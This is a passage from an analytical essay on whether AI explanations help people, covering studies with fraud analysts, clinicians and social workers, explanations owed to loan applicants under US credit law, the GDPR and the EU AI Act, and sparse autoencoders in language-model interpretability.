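A defender of general criteria could accept all these results and blame bad scores. That is a reasonable reply to Nguyen and colleagues, whose scores rewarded heatmaps for agreeing with people. Some faithfulness scores are flawed too. The two in *DocXEval* that didn't correlate with any others were also unreliable at telling explanation methods apart.

Better scores may be possible. *Good-looking but Lacking Faithfulness* (2023) proposes a new faithfulness test. A method that beat Integrated Gradients on this test was also better at revealing a misleading background. But the researchers measured both results by computer, so we don't know whether the better method would help a person.

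Colin and colleagues' data contain a more promising example. They calculated how similar the highlighted regions looked in the two classes. They reasoned that a heatmap is useless for telling two kinds of fox apart if it highlights ears that look the same on both. For huskies and wolves, ranking the six methods from least to most similar regions also ranks them from most to least useful, apart from a near tie for last place. The match was much looser for leaves. The researchers devised the score to explain the failure on foxes, so it still needs to be tested on new pictures.

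Combining existing scores seems less promising. *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?* (2026) found that common scores for counterfactual explanations correlated only weakly with people's ratings, and that the correlations varied by dataset. Models that used several scores to predict the ratings did little better, and often got worse as the researchers added more scores. But ratings are a doubtful target, because they predicted performance poorly in the experiments by Hase and Bansal and by Buçinca and colleagues.

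The main difficulty for the reply is that a better score has to predict something about people, and different measures of how people do can favor different explanations. If a score perfectly predicted accuracy in Buçinca and colleagues' proxy task, their two explanations would score equally. If it predicted how often people recover from the AI's mistakes, similar meals would score much higher than the list of ingredients. If it predicted which explanation people prefer while making real decisions, the list of ingredients would score higher.

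## Tests with fraud analysts, clinicians and social workers

Most participants in the experiments so far were students or online workers doing unfamiliar tasks. A few researchers have tested explanations on professionals doing their own jobs. Two of these studies involved the same three fraud analysts. The second repeated the first under more realistic conditions and reached a more negative conclusion about explanations.

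### Fraud analysts at an online retailer

The analysts reviewed orders for a large online retailer, whose model scores each order's fraud risk from 0 to 1,000. The retailer automatically approves orders that score below 500 and declines those above 617. Analysts review the ones in between, so they mostly see orders with inconclusive scores.

In *How can I choose an explainer?*, Jesus, Bento and colleagues (2021) had the analysts judge real past orders in three stages. In the first, the analysts saw only the details of each order, such as the shipping address and payment history. In the second, they also saw the model's score, and in the third, an explanation as well. The explanations came from LIME, SHAP or TreeInterpreter, an attribution method for models made of decision trees. Each explanation listed the six most important features, in red if they raised the score and in green if they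 lowered it.

| What the analysts saw | Accuracy | Fraud caught | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order details only | 62.0% | 35.9% | 59.5 s |
| Details and score | 51.0% | 25.0% | 44.6 s |
| Details, score and LIME | 58.6% | 27.0% | 50.3 s |
| Details, score and TreeInterpreter | 56.5% | 25.6% | 43.0 s |
| Details, score and SHAP | 59.7% | 31.1% | 45.7 s |

Half of the orders were fraudulent, so random guessing would be right 50% of the time. The analysts were most accurate without any help from the model. Seeing its score made them faster but barely more accurate than guessing. Explanations seemed to recover much of the lost accuracy.

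However, the improvement from explanations was not statistically significant. The largest gain over the score alone was 8.7 points, with SHAP, and the margin of error for groups of 200 and 300 orders is about 9 points either way. Amarasinghe and colleagues, who ran the later study, call this gain significant, which makes the two studies look more contradictory than they are.

The analysts gave LIME the lowest ratings for helping them decide faster. LIME used only 34 of the model's 111 features, and one feature appeared in about 90% of its explanations, so the explanations may have given the analysts little help in telling orders apart.

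### More realistic orders, choices and costs

Amarasinghe and colleagues went back to the same retailer, model and analysts, using orders the analysts hadn't seen before. They made seven changes.

| | Jesus and colleagues | Amarasinghe and colleagues | Why it mattered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of fraud | 50% | 15%, the actual rate | Analysts expect most orders to be legitimate |
| Main measure | Accuracy | Money lost through mistakes | Orders differ in value, and missed fraud costs more than a wrongly declined order |
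| Choices | Approve or decline | Approve, decline or escalate to a senior analyst | Analysts can escalate orders in their real work |
| Fake explanations | None | Random features and irrelevant features | Any explanation might make people more careful |
| Orders per group | 200 or 300 | 500 | Larger groups give more precise results |
| Questions after each decision | Only with explanations | In every group | Ratings need a baseline |
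| Interviews afterwards | None | All three analysts | Analysts could say how they had used the explanations |

The new measure, percent dollar regret, is the share of possible revenue that the retailer loses through wrong decisions:

$$\text{regret} = \frac{\sum_{\text{declined legitimate}} (\beta + \delta\lambda)\,v_i \;+ \sum_{\text{approved fraudulent}} \alpha\,v_i}{\sum_{\text{all legitimate}} (1+\lambda)\,v_i}$$

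Here *v* is the value of an order, and λ is the value of the customer's future orders as a multiple of *v*. The researchers set λ at 3. They assumed that a retailer that declines a legitimate order has a 50% chance (β) of losing the sale and a 10% chance (δ) of losing the customer. Approving a fraudulent order costs three times (α) its value, because the retailer loses the item, pays a surcharge and may attract more fraud. Declining a legitimate $100 order therefore costs $80 on average, while approving a fraudulent one costs $300.

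Suppose the analysts review 100 orders of $100 each, 15 of them fraudulent. Someone who approved every order would be right 85% of the time, more often than the analysts in any group. But the mistakes would cost 15 × $300 = $4,500 out of a possible 85 × $400 = $34,000, a regret of 13.2%, and the analysts had lower regret than that in every group.

| What the analysts saw | Regret | Accuracy | Average time | Orders escalated |
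|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order details only | 9.5% | 76.6% | 79.2 s | 5.9% |
| Details and score | 8.9% | 82.2% | 51.3 s | 2.2% |
| Score and SHAP | 9.7% | 81.9% | 67.3 s | 3.2% |
| Score and TreeInterpreter | 10.0% | 80.9% | 65.6 s | 2.8% |
| Score and LIME | 11.6% | 83.2% | 57.7 s | 2.6% |
| Score and random features | 9.0% | 82.7% | 56.3 s | 1.2% |
| Score and irrelevant features | 9.7% | 81.2% | 62.2 s | 1.6% |

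None of the explanation methods significantly improved regret or accuracy compared with the score alone, and they did no better than the fake explanations. SHAP slowed the analysts by about 16 seconds per order and TreeInterpreter by about 14. LIME had the highest accuracy and the worst regret, although neither difference was significant.

The results are precise enough to rule out a large gain in accuracy. The three explanation groups combined were right 82.0% of the time, compared with 82.2% for the score alone. The margin of error is about 4 points if we treat the decisions as independent, so a gain of 6 to 9 points, as in the earlier study, would probably have shown up. The evidence on catching fraud is weaker, because each group contained only about 75 fraudulent orders.

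The effects on speed are less certain than they look, because the researchers added ten minutes for every escalated order to account for the senior analyst's time. About 22 of the 28 seconds that the score saved came from fewer escalations, and about 6 of SHAP's 16 extra seconds came from five more escalations among 500 orders.

The sequence of the groups could also have affected the results. With only three analysts, the researchers randomly assigned orders to groups, but every analyst went through the same stages, seeing SHAP explanations first and fake ones last. The analysts may have become faster with practice or learned to ignore explanations.

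### What the analysts did with the explanations

Real explanations made the analysts more confident without making them more accurate. They said they were sure of 24% of their decisions with the score alone and 27% to 36% with an explanation. They were less confident with the fake explanations and rated the available information much lower, so they could recognize a bad explanation.

Amarasinghe and colleagues describe the interviews in a longer version of the paper. One analyst reported ignoring explanations that didn't make sense, while another carefully checked them against the order. At least some analysts seem to have checked more thoroughly than they would at work, which could explain part of the slowdown.

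The analysts wanted explanations they could easily compare with the order and with their team's past decisions. One analyst suggested putting all the important information in one window to avoid scrolling. This fits the theory that explanations help when they make an answer easier to check. A list of six features shows the analyst what affected the score, but the analyst still has to find out whether the customer is genuine.

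The fraud analysts' goals also changed from week to week. Managers might ask them to focus on high-value orders or to work faster around Black Friday. An explanation that takes an extra 15 seconds to read could be worthwhile for a $5,000 order in March but not for a $50 order in late November. So a single measure of success may not be enough, even for one analyst doing one job.

Amarasinghe and colleagues conclude that seemingly small choices in an experiment's design can change its result. That is plausible, but they changed several things at once, so we can't tell which change mattered. The two studies differ most clearly in the effect of the score, which lowered accuracy in one and raised it in the other. Neither study found that explanations significantly improved accuracy over the score alone.

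### Clinicians and deliberately biased models

Some medical studies can't separate the effect of the explanation from that of the prediction. In one that Amarasinghe and colleagues discuss, five anesthesiologists predicted dangerously low oxygen levels better with a model's predictions and SHAP explanations than with neither, but nobody saw the predictions without the explanations.

*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) compared AI predictions with and without explanations in a study of 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants. The Hospitalist reports that they came from 13 US states and read nine descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure. They judged whether each patient had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. The researchers randomly assigned 226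 participants to see the AI's predictions with heatmaps over the chest X-rays, and 231 to see only the predictions.

Some predictions came from a sound model and others from models that the researchers had deliberately biased. One biased model gave a high probability of pneumonia to patients aged 80 or over. Without AI, the clinicians were right 73.0% of the time. The table shows how their accuracy changed, in percentage points.

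| Model | Prediction only | Prediction and heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Sound | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased | −11.3 | −9.1 |

Most of the 4.4-point gain, the study's main positive result, came from the prediction. The heatmap added only 1.5 points, too little for a study of this size to distinguish from no effect. With biased models, heatmaps reduced the harm by about 2.3 points, but the 95% confidence interval (−2.7 to 7.2) includes zero. Heatmaps may therefore have helped slightly, but they clearly didn't protect clinicians from most of the harm.

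Jabbour said in the Michigan Medicine article *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* that much work remains to develop better explanation tools. Clearer heatmaps might help, but the problem could also be that a heatmap shows only which parts of an image the model used. A clinician who sees that the model used the right part of the lungs still doesn't know whether it interpreted that part correctly.

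HospiMedica's *New Study Highlights Benefits and Risks of AI Explanations in Clinical Diagnosis* reports that clinicians in a more recent study, published in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026, performed best when they saw only the AI's prediction, without an explanation. Seeing an explanation before forming their own view also made people rely more on the AI. The study suggests asking users to commit to an initial diagnosis before they see the AI's output.

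### Marks on brain scans

The strongest positive result in medicine comes from *Underreliance Harms Human-AI Collaboration More Than Overreliance in Medical Imaging* (Gaube, Jussupow and colleagues, 2024). In the study, 125 radiologists, other doctors and medical trainees from ten countries looked for bleeding in 50 head scans. Each person reviewed every scan in three separate sessions, once without AI, once with the AI's prediction, and once with both the prediction and annotations on the scan. The annotations improved performance and confidence, particularly on difficult scans that showed bleeding.

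*Explainable AI Improves Diagnostic Accuracy in Brain Scans* (Yesil, 2026) reports the main figures from the study, which *The Lancet Digital Health* published in 2026. Correct advice with annotations multiplied the odds of a correct diagnosis by 1.84 (95% confidence interval 1.49 to 2.28). Someone who is right 80% of the time alone would be right 88% of the time with this advice, because the odds would rise from 4 to 7.36.

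This figure overstates what the annotations contributed, because it compares annotated advice with no AI. It also covers only cases where the advice was correct, and the AI was wrong on 20% of the scans. The reduction in under-reliance, or rejecting correct advice, is better evidence that the annotations themselves helped. The annotations didn't make people significantly faster, perhaps because checking the marked area takes time.

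Under-reliance did more harm in this study than over-reliance, but that result depends partly on the AI's accuracy. With 50 scans and an AI that is right 80% of the time, people have 40 chances to reject correct advice and only 10 to accept wrong advice. Rejecting 10% of the correct advice would cause four mistakes, while accepting 30% of the wrong advice would cause three. With a less accurate AI, over-reliance could easily do more harm.

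*Calibrating Reliance* also found that ignoring the AI was the bigger problem, in simulations with over 300 medical professionals across six types of diagnosis. AI advice improved their average accuracy by only two points. But RSNA's *Incorrect AI Advice Influences Diagnostic Decisions* (2024) warns that doctors may rely too much on AI that points to a specific area of an X-ray. Healthcare in Europe reports that this warning comes from a study of 220 doctors.

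The positive and null results may differ because the annotations made the model's answers easier to check than the heatmaps did in Jabbour and colleagues' study. A mark on a brain scan shows a doctor where to look for bleeding, and the doctor can then check whether it is there. The three diagnoses in the heatmap study are harder to confirm by looking at one part of an X-ray. This explanation fits the theory about checking answers, but neither study tested it directly.

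The reader's expertise may also matter. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI advice on x-rays improves interpretation among nonexperts* describes an earlier X-ray study in which AI advice clearly helped internal medicine and emergency doctors but helped radiologists only slightly. People in the same profession can also respond differently. *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, by Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues, tested explanations for a model that estimates fetal age from images. The explanations helped some clinicians and made others less accurate.

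### Radiologists with opaque tools at work

All of these medical studies used past or invented cases, so no patient's treatment depended on the answers. *To Engage or Not to Engage with AI for Critical Judgments* (Lebovitz, Lifshitz-Assaf and Levina, 2022) instead studied radiologists during their ordinary work at a major US hospital. Three departments used AI tools, one for breast cancer, one for lung cancer and one for estimating the age of children's bones.

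The tools often disagreed with the radiologists' first impression without giving a reason, which left the radiologists less certain. Only those who diagnosed lung cancer took the AI's results into account regularly. They worked to reconcile the results with what they saw themselves. Radiologists in the other two departments didn't do this, and the AI's results didn't become part of their final judgments.

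This is good evidence that opacity can be an obstacle at work, not just a complaint clinicians make in interviews. But the lung radiologists overcame it without better explanations. Having the time and opportunity to investigate a disagreement may matter as much as what the tool displays. The departments also used different tools and made different diagnoses, and the study didn't measure whether the lung radiologists became more accurate, so it can't show that their approach was better for patients.

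The benefits of AI tools themselves, not only of their explanations, may not carry over from the laboratory to hospitals. In *Does AI Improve Diagnostic Accuracy of Intracranial Haemorrhage?*, Enesco describes a test of an AI tool for detecting brain bleeds during normal hospital work. The tool didn't improve radiologists' accuracy, and reports on scans with bleeding took an average of 149.9 minutes with AI and 147.1 without it. The study didn't test explanations, but its results are a reason for caution about assuming that annotations would help as much in a busy hospital as they did in an experiment.

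### Social workers who screen reports about children

Social workers decide which reports of possible child abuse or neglect to investigate. In *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare* (2022), Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues observed and interviewed workers at an agency that gives them a risk score for each case. The workers often had information about a family that the model didn't, and this affected how much weight they gave the score. They also knew that the model predicted a long-term outcome, while they were mainly concerned with whether a child was safe now.

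A SHAP chart could accurately show which records had raised the score without showing what the score predicts or what information it leaves out. A worker needs to know both to use the score well. For example, a worker who knows about a recent change at home needs to know whether the score takes it into account.

In *"Why Do I Care What's Similar?"* (2022), the same researchers then showed 12 social workers possible new designs for the tool. The workers wanted to understand the score and add their own knowledge of the case. Some questioned whether past cases that looked similar in the data should influence a decision about a different family. A loan officer might find such cases reassuring, but a social worker may think it unfair to judge a family by what happened to others.

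Amarasinghe and colleagues point out that research of this kind explores what users need but doesn't measure whether explanations help them. Measuring this would be difficult in child welfare, because when a worker decides not to investigate, nobody may ever find out whether the child was in danger. A study that treated later placement in foster care as the correct answer would also favor explanations that persuade workers to follow a model trained to predict placement.

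### Does "no benefit found" mean no benefit?

What we can conclude when a study finds no clear benefit depends on how large a benefit would be worth having and whether the study could have detected it. The test with fraud analysts would probably have detected a 6-point gain in accuracy, but not a 2-point gain. In Jabbour and colleagues' study, the possible 1.5-point gain from heatmaps with a sound model would mean 15 more correct assessments per 1,000. A hospital might want that if heatmaps cost almost nothing to display. The study neither establishes this gain nor rules it out.

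More participants would help, but experts are scarce. The three analysts were the retailer's entire fraud team, so Amarasinghe and colleagues could only enlarge the study by having them review more orders. Additional orders make the average for these three people more precise but don't show how other analysts would respond. Studies across several companies would be more informative, although each company would have its own model, customers and costs.

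Realistic tests also take a long time to organize and publish. Participants in the brain-scan study reviewed scans in 2023, and the journal article appeared in 2026. The fraud studies used orders from 2019. A hospital or retailer may have replaced its model by the time the results are published. The studies are more useful for learning how people respond to a type of explanation than for choosing a product.

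Success is also harder to define in realistic tests. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, by Strong, Rogers and colleagues, reviewed 140 studies and found that they defined effectiveness inconsistently. A doctor might care about missed bleeding, while a hospital also cares about false alarms and time. Dollar regret is a good attempt to combine such concerns into one measure, but it relies on judgment. Amarasinghe and colleagues had no data on how often a wrongly declined customer pays with another card, so they assumed it was half the time. They report that their findings hold when such assumptions change.

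Each experiment tested an explanation for one purpose over a short period, which is the strongest reason not to conclude that the explanation is useless. The fraud analysts didn't get the feedback they normally get on their decisions, and they might have learned to use the explanations better over time. A SHAP chart that only slows down an analyst might still help the retailer's data scientists find an error in the model.

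Still, a company that wants to show SHAP charts to its fraud analysts should have some evidence that the charts help. These studies provide little, and Vaccaro and colleagues' meta-analysis of human–AI experiments also found no significant overall benefit from explanations. Popular general-purpose methods failed to help in a real job, which supports the weak claim that general criteria are not enough. The strong claim, that different purposes need different criteria, isn't established, because none of these experiments gave the same professionals the same explanations for two purposes.

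## Explanations for people subject to automated decisions

Fraud analysts and doctors see many cases, so they can learn how a model behaves. A refused loan applicant usually sees one decision, can't run the model and has more at stake than anyone else involved. The interviews with practitioners suggested that companies rarely give explanations to the people affected, so there is less evidence about which explanations help them.

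### Three aims and one refused loan

A refused applicant may want to understand the decision, contest it or get a different result next time. The applicant in the earlier example scored 0.55 when the average was 0.75. Missed payments contributed −0.15, debt −0.10 and income +0.05. Suppose the cut-off is 0.60, and the bank recorded the applicant's income as €30,000 when it is €36,000. Correcting the income would raise the score to 0.62, while reducing the debt by €2,000 without correcting the income would raise it to 0.61.

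| Aim | Most useful statement |
|---|---|
| Understand the decision | Your missed payments lowered your score the most, followed by your debt. |
| Contest it | We recorded your income as €30,000. |
| Change the next one | If you paid off €2,000 of debt, your score would be above the cut-off. |

Missed payments are the main reason for the low score, but the bank recorded them correctly and the applicant can't undo them. The incorrect income figure is the best ground for an appeal, but a list of reasons for the refusal would leave it out, because even the wrong figure was above average and raised the score. The debt mattered less than the missed payments, but the applicant can reduce it.

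All three statements are true of the same model, so the bank can't use faithfulness to choose which one to send. It could send all three, but if the model used hundreds of features, the bank would have to leave most of them out.

### Which explanations seem fair

Binns, Van Kleek and colleagues (2018), in *'It's Reducing a Human Being to a Percentage'*, studied how explanations affect people's sense of whether an automated decision is just. They wrote fictional cases in which a computer refused someone a loan or a promotion, denied them the cheapest car insurance, moved them off an overbooked flight or froze their bank account. They compared four types of explanation:

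- Input influence was a form of feature attribution.
- Sensitivity was a set of counterfactual explanations, one for each feature.
- Case-based explanations described a similar person from the past. One told a driver about a previous customer, Claire, who had an accident the following year.
- Demographic explanations gave statistics for people of the same age, gender, income level or occupation.

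In the first study, 19 people discussed the cases aloud. Some objected to any judgment based on how other people had behaved. Others accepted a refusal if it came with a realistic alternative, such as asking for a smaller loan. One participant complained that a demographic statistic offered "no information you can do anything with".

In the second study, 325 people in five groups each rated 12 cases. Each group saw one type of explanation or none. The researchers dropped the flight cases because nearly everyone in the first study had found them unfair. The type of explanation generally made no significant difference to whether people thought the process was fair or the outcome deserved. One of the few exceptions, the fairness of the process in loan cases, only just reached significance (p = 0.046), which could easily happen by chance with so many comparisons.

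The third study had a different result. Its 65 participants saw all four types of explanation for the same customer, whom four lenders or insurers had turned down, and rated case-based explanations as less fair than sensitivity explanations. An applicant who gets one letter from one bank is closer to the situation in the second study, where the type of explanation hardly mattered.

Participants gave low ratings to explanations based on similar cases, although designers have recommended this type for loan officers. Evidence that officers made better decisions with similar cases while applicants did better with counterfactuals would support the strong claim that different purposes need different criteria. But Binns and colleagues didn't study loan officers, and they measured applicants' perceptions only by having people imagine someone else's refusal.

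Perceived fairness is also a doubtful goal. An applicant who reads about Claire may realize that the decision depends heavily on what strangers did, which is useful to know when deciding whether to object. In the second study, people's ratings of how well they understood a decision correlated at only 0.40 with their ratings of how fair the process was. Binns and colleagues worry that an explanation could make a decision seem more just by exploiting people's biases. Nobody in their studies appealed a decision or applied again, so the results don't show which explanation would have helped them do so.

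### What counterfactual advice takes for granted

People affected by decisions often prefer explanations that show how to get a better outcome, according to work by Byrne cited in *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations* (2026). In *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*, Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019) argue that counterfactual explanations, which seem ideal for this, work as advice only if several assumptions about the applicant and the model are true.

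One assumption is that a change in a feature corresponds to something a person can do. Barocas and colleagues give the example of a model that uses income and time in the current job. Suppose it gives one point for every $1,000 of income and ten points for every year in the job, and an applicant needs 65 points. Someone who earns $40,000 and has been in their job for two years has 60. The bank could truthfully tell them that $5,000 more income would have been enough.

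| What the applicant does | Income | Years in job | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $40,000 | 2 | 60 |
| Takes a new job that pays more | $50,000 | 0 | 50 |
| Waits three months for a small raise | $43,000 | 2.25 | 65.5 |

The applicant who gets twice the recommended income increase by changing jobs ends up further from qualifying for the loan, while the one who waits qualifies with a smaller increase than the bank suggested. If the bank mentions only income, applicants may not know that leaving a job could hurt their chances.

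To decide which change is smallest, the bank also needs a common scale for dollars and years. Software usually takes this scale from the spread of values in the training data. Barocas and colleagues imagine one lender whose data make a year in the job equivalent to $5,000 of income, and another whose data make a year equivalent to $10,000. Suppose an applicant could qualify with either $8,000 more income or one more year in the job. The first lender would count the raise as 1.6 years and recommend staying in the job another year, while the second would count it as 0.8 years and recommend the raise.

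Neither scale reflects how hard the change would be for this applicant. One person might get a raise easily, while another would need months of grueling work. Changes can also affect the rest of someone's life. Advice to stay in the same job to get a loan would be bad for someone who needs a new job for its health insurance.

Advice can also fail because of the model. Lenders retrain their models, so someone who spends a year following the advice may face different rules. A model may favor people with two to four years in a job over those with five or more, so someone who waits too long loses the benefit. If the bank explains how to qualify for an expensive loan, the applicant may never learn that a different change would have led to a cheaper one, and the bank profits from not telling them.

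In *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) had already suggested giving people several counterfactuals, and combining changes in income with changes in career so that the alternative is realistic. Barocas and colleagues report that Wachter and colleagues also proposed requiring lenders to honor their advice even if the model has changed. Offering several counterfactuals would also ease the conflict between recourse and robustness. But Barocas and colleagues point out that enough counterfactuals could let someone reconstruct the model, which lenders want to keep secret. Tailoring the advice to each applicant instead would require the lender to know about their health, family and plans, which would seriously compromise their privacy.

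Barocas and colleagues argue from examples rather than data, so their paper doesn't show how often counterfactual advice goes wrong. They recommend studying what people do after receiving an explanation, including how earlier applicants went from refusal to approval. They also suggest exploring a legal duty for lenders to give explanations in the applicant's best interests, similar to a lawyer's duty to a client.

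### Reasons instead of advice

Barocas and colleagues compare counterfactuals with US credit law, which takes a different approach. A lender that refuses credit must give its principal reasons, usually no more than four, but it doesn't have to explain how a factor counted against the applicant. For example, it can give "length of residence" as a reason without saying whether the residence was too short.

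The official guidance describes two ways of finding the principal reasons. A lender can look for the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below the average of people who only just passed, or furthest below the average of all applicants. The following points are invented to show how the two methods can differ.

| Factor | Applicant | Average of those who just passed | Average of all applicants |
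|---|---|---|---|
| Missed payments | 10 | 15 | 28 |
| Debt | 12 | 20 | 24 |

Compared with people who just passed, the applicant is 5 points short on missed payments and 8 short on debt, so debt is the main reason. Compared with everyone, the applicant is 18 points short on missed payments and 12 short on debt, so missed payments are the main reason. As with Shapley values, the answer depends on the reference point, which the lender chooses here.

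Principal reasons and counterfactuals can require opposite choices of feature. A counterfactual meant as advice should leave out whatever the applicant can't change. But if a refusal depended largely on race, the applicant needs to know that to contest it. A counterfactual that mentioned only income could be true and still lead the applicant to believe that the outcome had been under their control. This is a good argument for the strong claim, because being easy to change is a reason to include a feature for one purpose and can be a reason to leave it out for another.

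### An explanation the recipient can understand

In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions. The EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) interpreted this phrase in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). In that case, a mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet found her credit standing insufficient.

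Dun & Bradstreet gave her a score and said it had weighted certain data about her equally. This information suggested that her credit was very good, which was inconsistent with the refusal. An Austrian court asked an expert what the company should disclose. The expert's list included the data the company had used, the formula, her value for each factor, and scores calculated by the same rule over about a year.

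The CJEU ruled that she had a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to her data. The explanation has to be concise, intelligible and easily accessible, and she must be able to understand which of her data the company used. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough. The main purpose of the right is to let people express their view of the decision and contest it.

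The judgment makes intelligibility to the recipient a legal requirement, along with a form of faithfulness. A perfectly accurate formula would not be enough, because the customer couldn't use it, and neither would a clear description of a procedure the company hadn't applied. This supports treating faithfulness as a minimum standard and judging the rest of an explanation by its audience and purpose. The judgment sets out what the law requires, but it provides no evidence about which explanations people understand.

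The judgment also gives no method for measuring understanding. A court could find an explanation clear without checking whether applicants understand it. Some data scientists felt confident about charts they had misread, which is a good reason to test applicants' understanding directly, for example by asking them which of their data mattered and whether they can spot a mistake.

The CJEU suggested that an explanation could be clear enough if it tells people how far different data would have changed the result. This is a counterfactual explanation, but it might not give someone enough to contest a decision. The applicant with the wrong income could learn that paying off €2,000 of debt would help and never discover the error. A separate part of the same GDPR article gives people access to their personal data, where the applicant could find the mistake, so someone who wants to appeal may need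 both the explanation and the data.

### Trade secrets

Dun & Bradstreet had argued that trade secrets excused it from disclosing more. The CJEU ruled that a company that makes this claim must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests on each side and decides how much the person can see. Austria therefore can't apply a general rule that denies access whenever it would reveal a trade secret.

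Applicants may still receive less than they asked for, and the process could be slow. Mondaq's *CJEU issues judgment on balancing the right of access* predicts further questions about when and how companies should consult an authority, and more work for the authorities.

Secrecy probably hinders checking an explanation more than it hinders understanding a decision. A bank can often describe its main reasons without revealing its formula, but an applicant who suspects those reasons are false may need the formula or other people's scores to prove it. A judge or regulator may then have to do the checking, and would need a more technical explanation than the applicant would.

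### Article 86 of the AI Act

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act gives people a further right to an explanation when an organization bases a decision about them on the output of certain high-risk AI systems, such as those that assess creditworthiness. The right applies if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects and the person considers that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. They can then ask for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and of the main elements of the decision.

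The GDPR's rules on automated decisions apply to decisions based solely on automated processing. Article 86 of the EU AI Act has no such condition, so it could cover a loan officer who considers a model's score and then refuses the loan. An attribution for the score would not fully explain the refusal, because the applicant also needs to know how the officer used the score.

It is less clear when people can use this right. *Zwischen Innovation und Verantwortung* (Stanciu, 2025) explains that it was due to apply from August 2, 2026. Six days before that date, an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force. It postpones until December 2, 2027 the main rules for the high-risk systems that Article 86 covers, according to the official text on EUR-Lex and FPF's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026).

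The amendment doesn't postpone Article 86, so the article has formally applied since August 2026. But the right depends on a system being high-risk, and the rules for classifying systems as high-risk don't apply until December 2027. People therefore probably can't use the right before then, although a court might disagree.

Even after that date, the Act will cover high-risk systems already in use only if their design changes significantly. The exception is systems intended for public authorities, which must comply by August 2030. A private bank that keeps its current loan model largely unchanged may therefore owe applicants no explanation under Article 86. Applicants the model refuses without human involvement would still have their rights under the GDPR.

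## Explaining language models to the people who build and audit them

Unlike a refused applicant, who sees almost nothing of the model behind the decision, researchers at an AI company can inspect every number inside a language model. They still struggle to explain its behavior, because there are billions of numbers and none is labeled. They want to know how to change what the model does, why it misbehaved, and whether it has tendencies that ordinary tests don't reveal.

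Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to answer these questions by studying a model's internal computations. For years, they mostly evaluated their tools without testing them on practical tasks. More of them now compare the tools with simpler methods for the same task, and the results have led some laboratories to change what they work on.

### Splitting a model's activity into features

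Each layer of a language model represents every word or piece of a word in a text as a list of thousands of numbers, called an activation. Researchers first tried to understand the individual neurons that compute these numbers, but many neurons seemed to respond to unrelated things. Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* describes a famous neuron in an image model that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The leading explanation was superposition, the idea that a network with too few neurons for all its concepts uses the same neurons for unrelated concepts.

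A sparse autoencoder is a second network that researchers train to undo this folding. It turns an activation *x* into a long list of feature strengths *f*, most of them zero, and then tries to rebuild the activation from that list. In a simple version,

$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_1 x + b_1), \qquad \hat{x} = W_2 f + b_2$$

where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and training sets the values of *W* and *b* to minimize

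$$\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert f \rVert_1$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second, weighted by λ, penalizes using many features or strong ones. A person or another language model then labels each feature by looking at the text that activates it, such as passages about government regulation.

Suppose an activation has only two numbers, (4, 1), and the autoencoder describes it with a single feature that reconstructs it as (4, 0). The squared error is 1, about 6% of the activation's squared length of 17. A second feature could remove the error, but a reader would then have two features to interpret. Reconstruction error roughly corresponds to faithfulness, and the number of active features corresponds to compactness. As with other explanations, improving one score often makes the other worse.

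Reconstruction scores can also make an autoencoder look better than it is. A model's loss measures how badly it predicts the next word. Say the loss is 1.5 normally, 11.5 if researchers delete the activation, and 2.0 if they replace it with the reconstruction. They could report that the autoencoder recovers (11.5 − 2.0)/(11.5 − 1.5) = 95% of the loss, even though a rise from 1.5 to 2.0 is severe. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated that inserting one of the best autoencoders of the time usually left a model predicting about as well as one trained with less than a tenth or a hundredth of the computing power. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind replied, "I think we just don't know how to evaluate SAE [sparse autoencoder] quality".

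### Comparing sparse autoencoders with simpler methods

Google DeepMind's interpretability team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) write that they would have progressed much faster if they had tested the autoencoders on practical tasks instead of trying to improve the trade-off between reconstruction and sparsity. They found autoencoders with lower error but didn't know how low the error had to be for any particular use.

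The team learned more from the practical tests. One test used probes, small classifiers that read a model's activations, for example to detect harmful requests. Contrary to the team's prediction, a probe using a few readable features generally did not work better on unfamiliar data than an ordinary probe. Autoencoders also did poorly at unlearning, which means removing particular knowledge from a model. The team still considers autoencoders useful for discovering things researchers weren't looking for.

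These results suggest that the best tool may depend on the purpose. A developer who knows what to detect can collect examples and train an ordinary probe. Someone who doesn't know what to look for has no examples to train a probe on, so a list of features could be more useful, even if each feature is a worse detector than a probe. This would support the strong claim that different purposes need different criteria, but the team didn't compare the same two tools on both jobs.

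Developers might also use features for steering, which means changing a model's activations as it writes to push its output toward some concept. To get more text about bridges, for instance, they could turn up a feature labeled "bridges". *AxBench* (2025), a benchmark for steering, found that even simple methods outperform sparse autoencoders. These methods include prompting (asking the model to write about bridges) and fine-tuning (training it further on suitable examples).

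Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, partly dispute this. They found that sparse autoencoders can steer almost as well as LoRA, a lightweight form of fine-tuning, if researchers use a supervised method to select and label the features. The poor results were therefore partly due to badly chosen features. However, supervision gives up some of the autoencoders' original appeal, which was finding features without anyone specifying a concept in advance.

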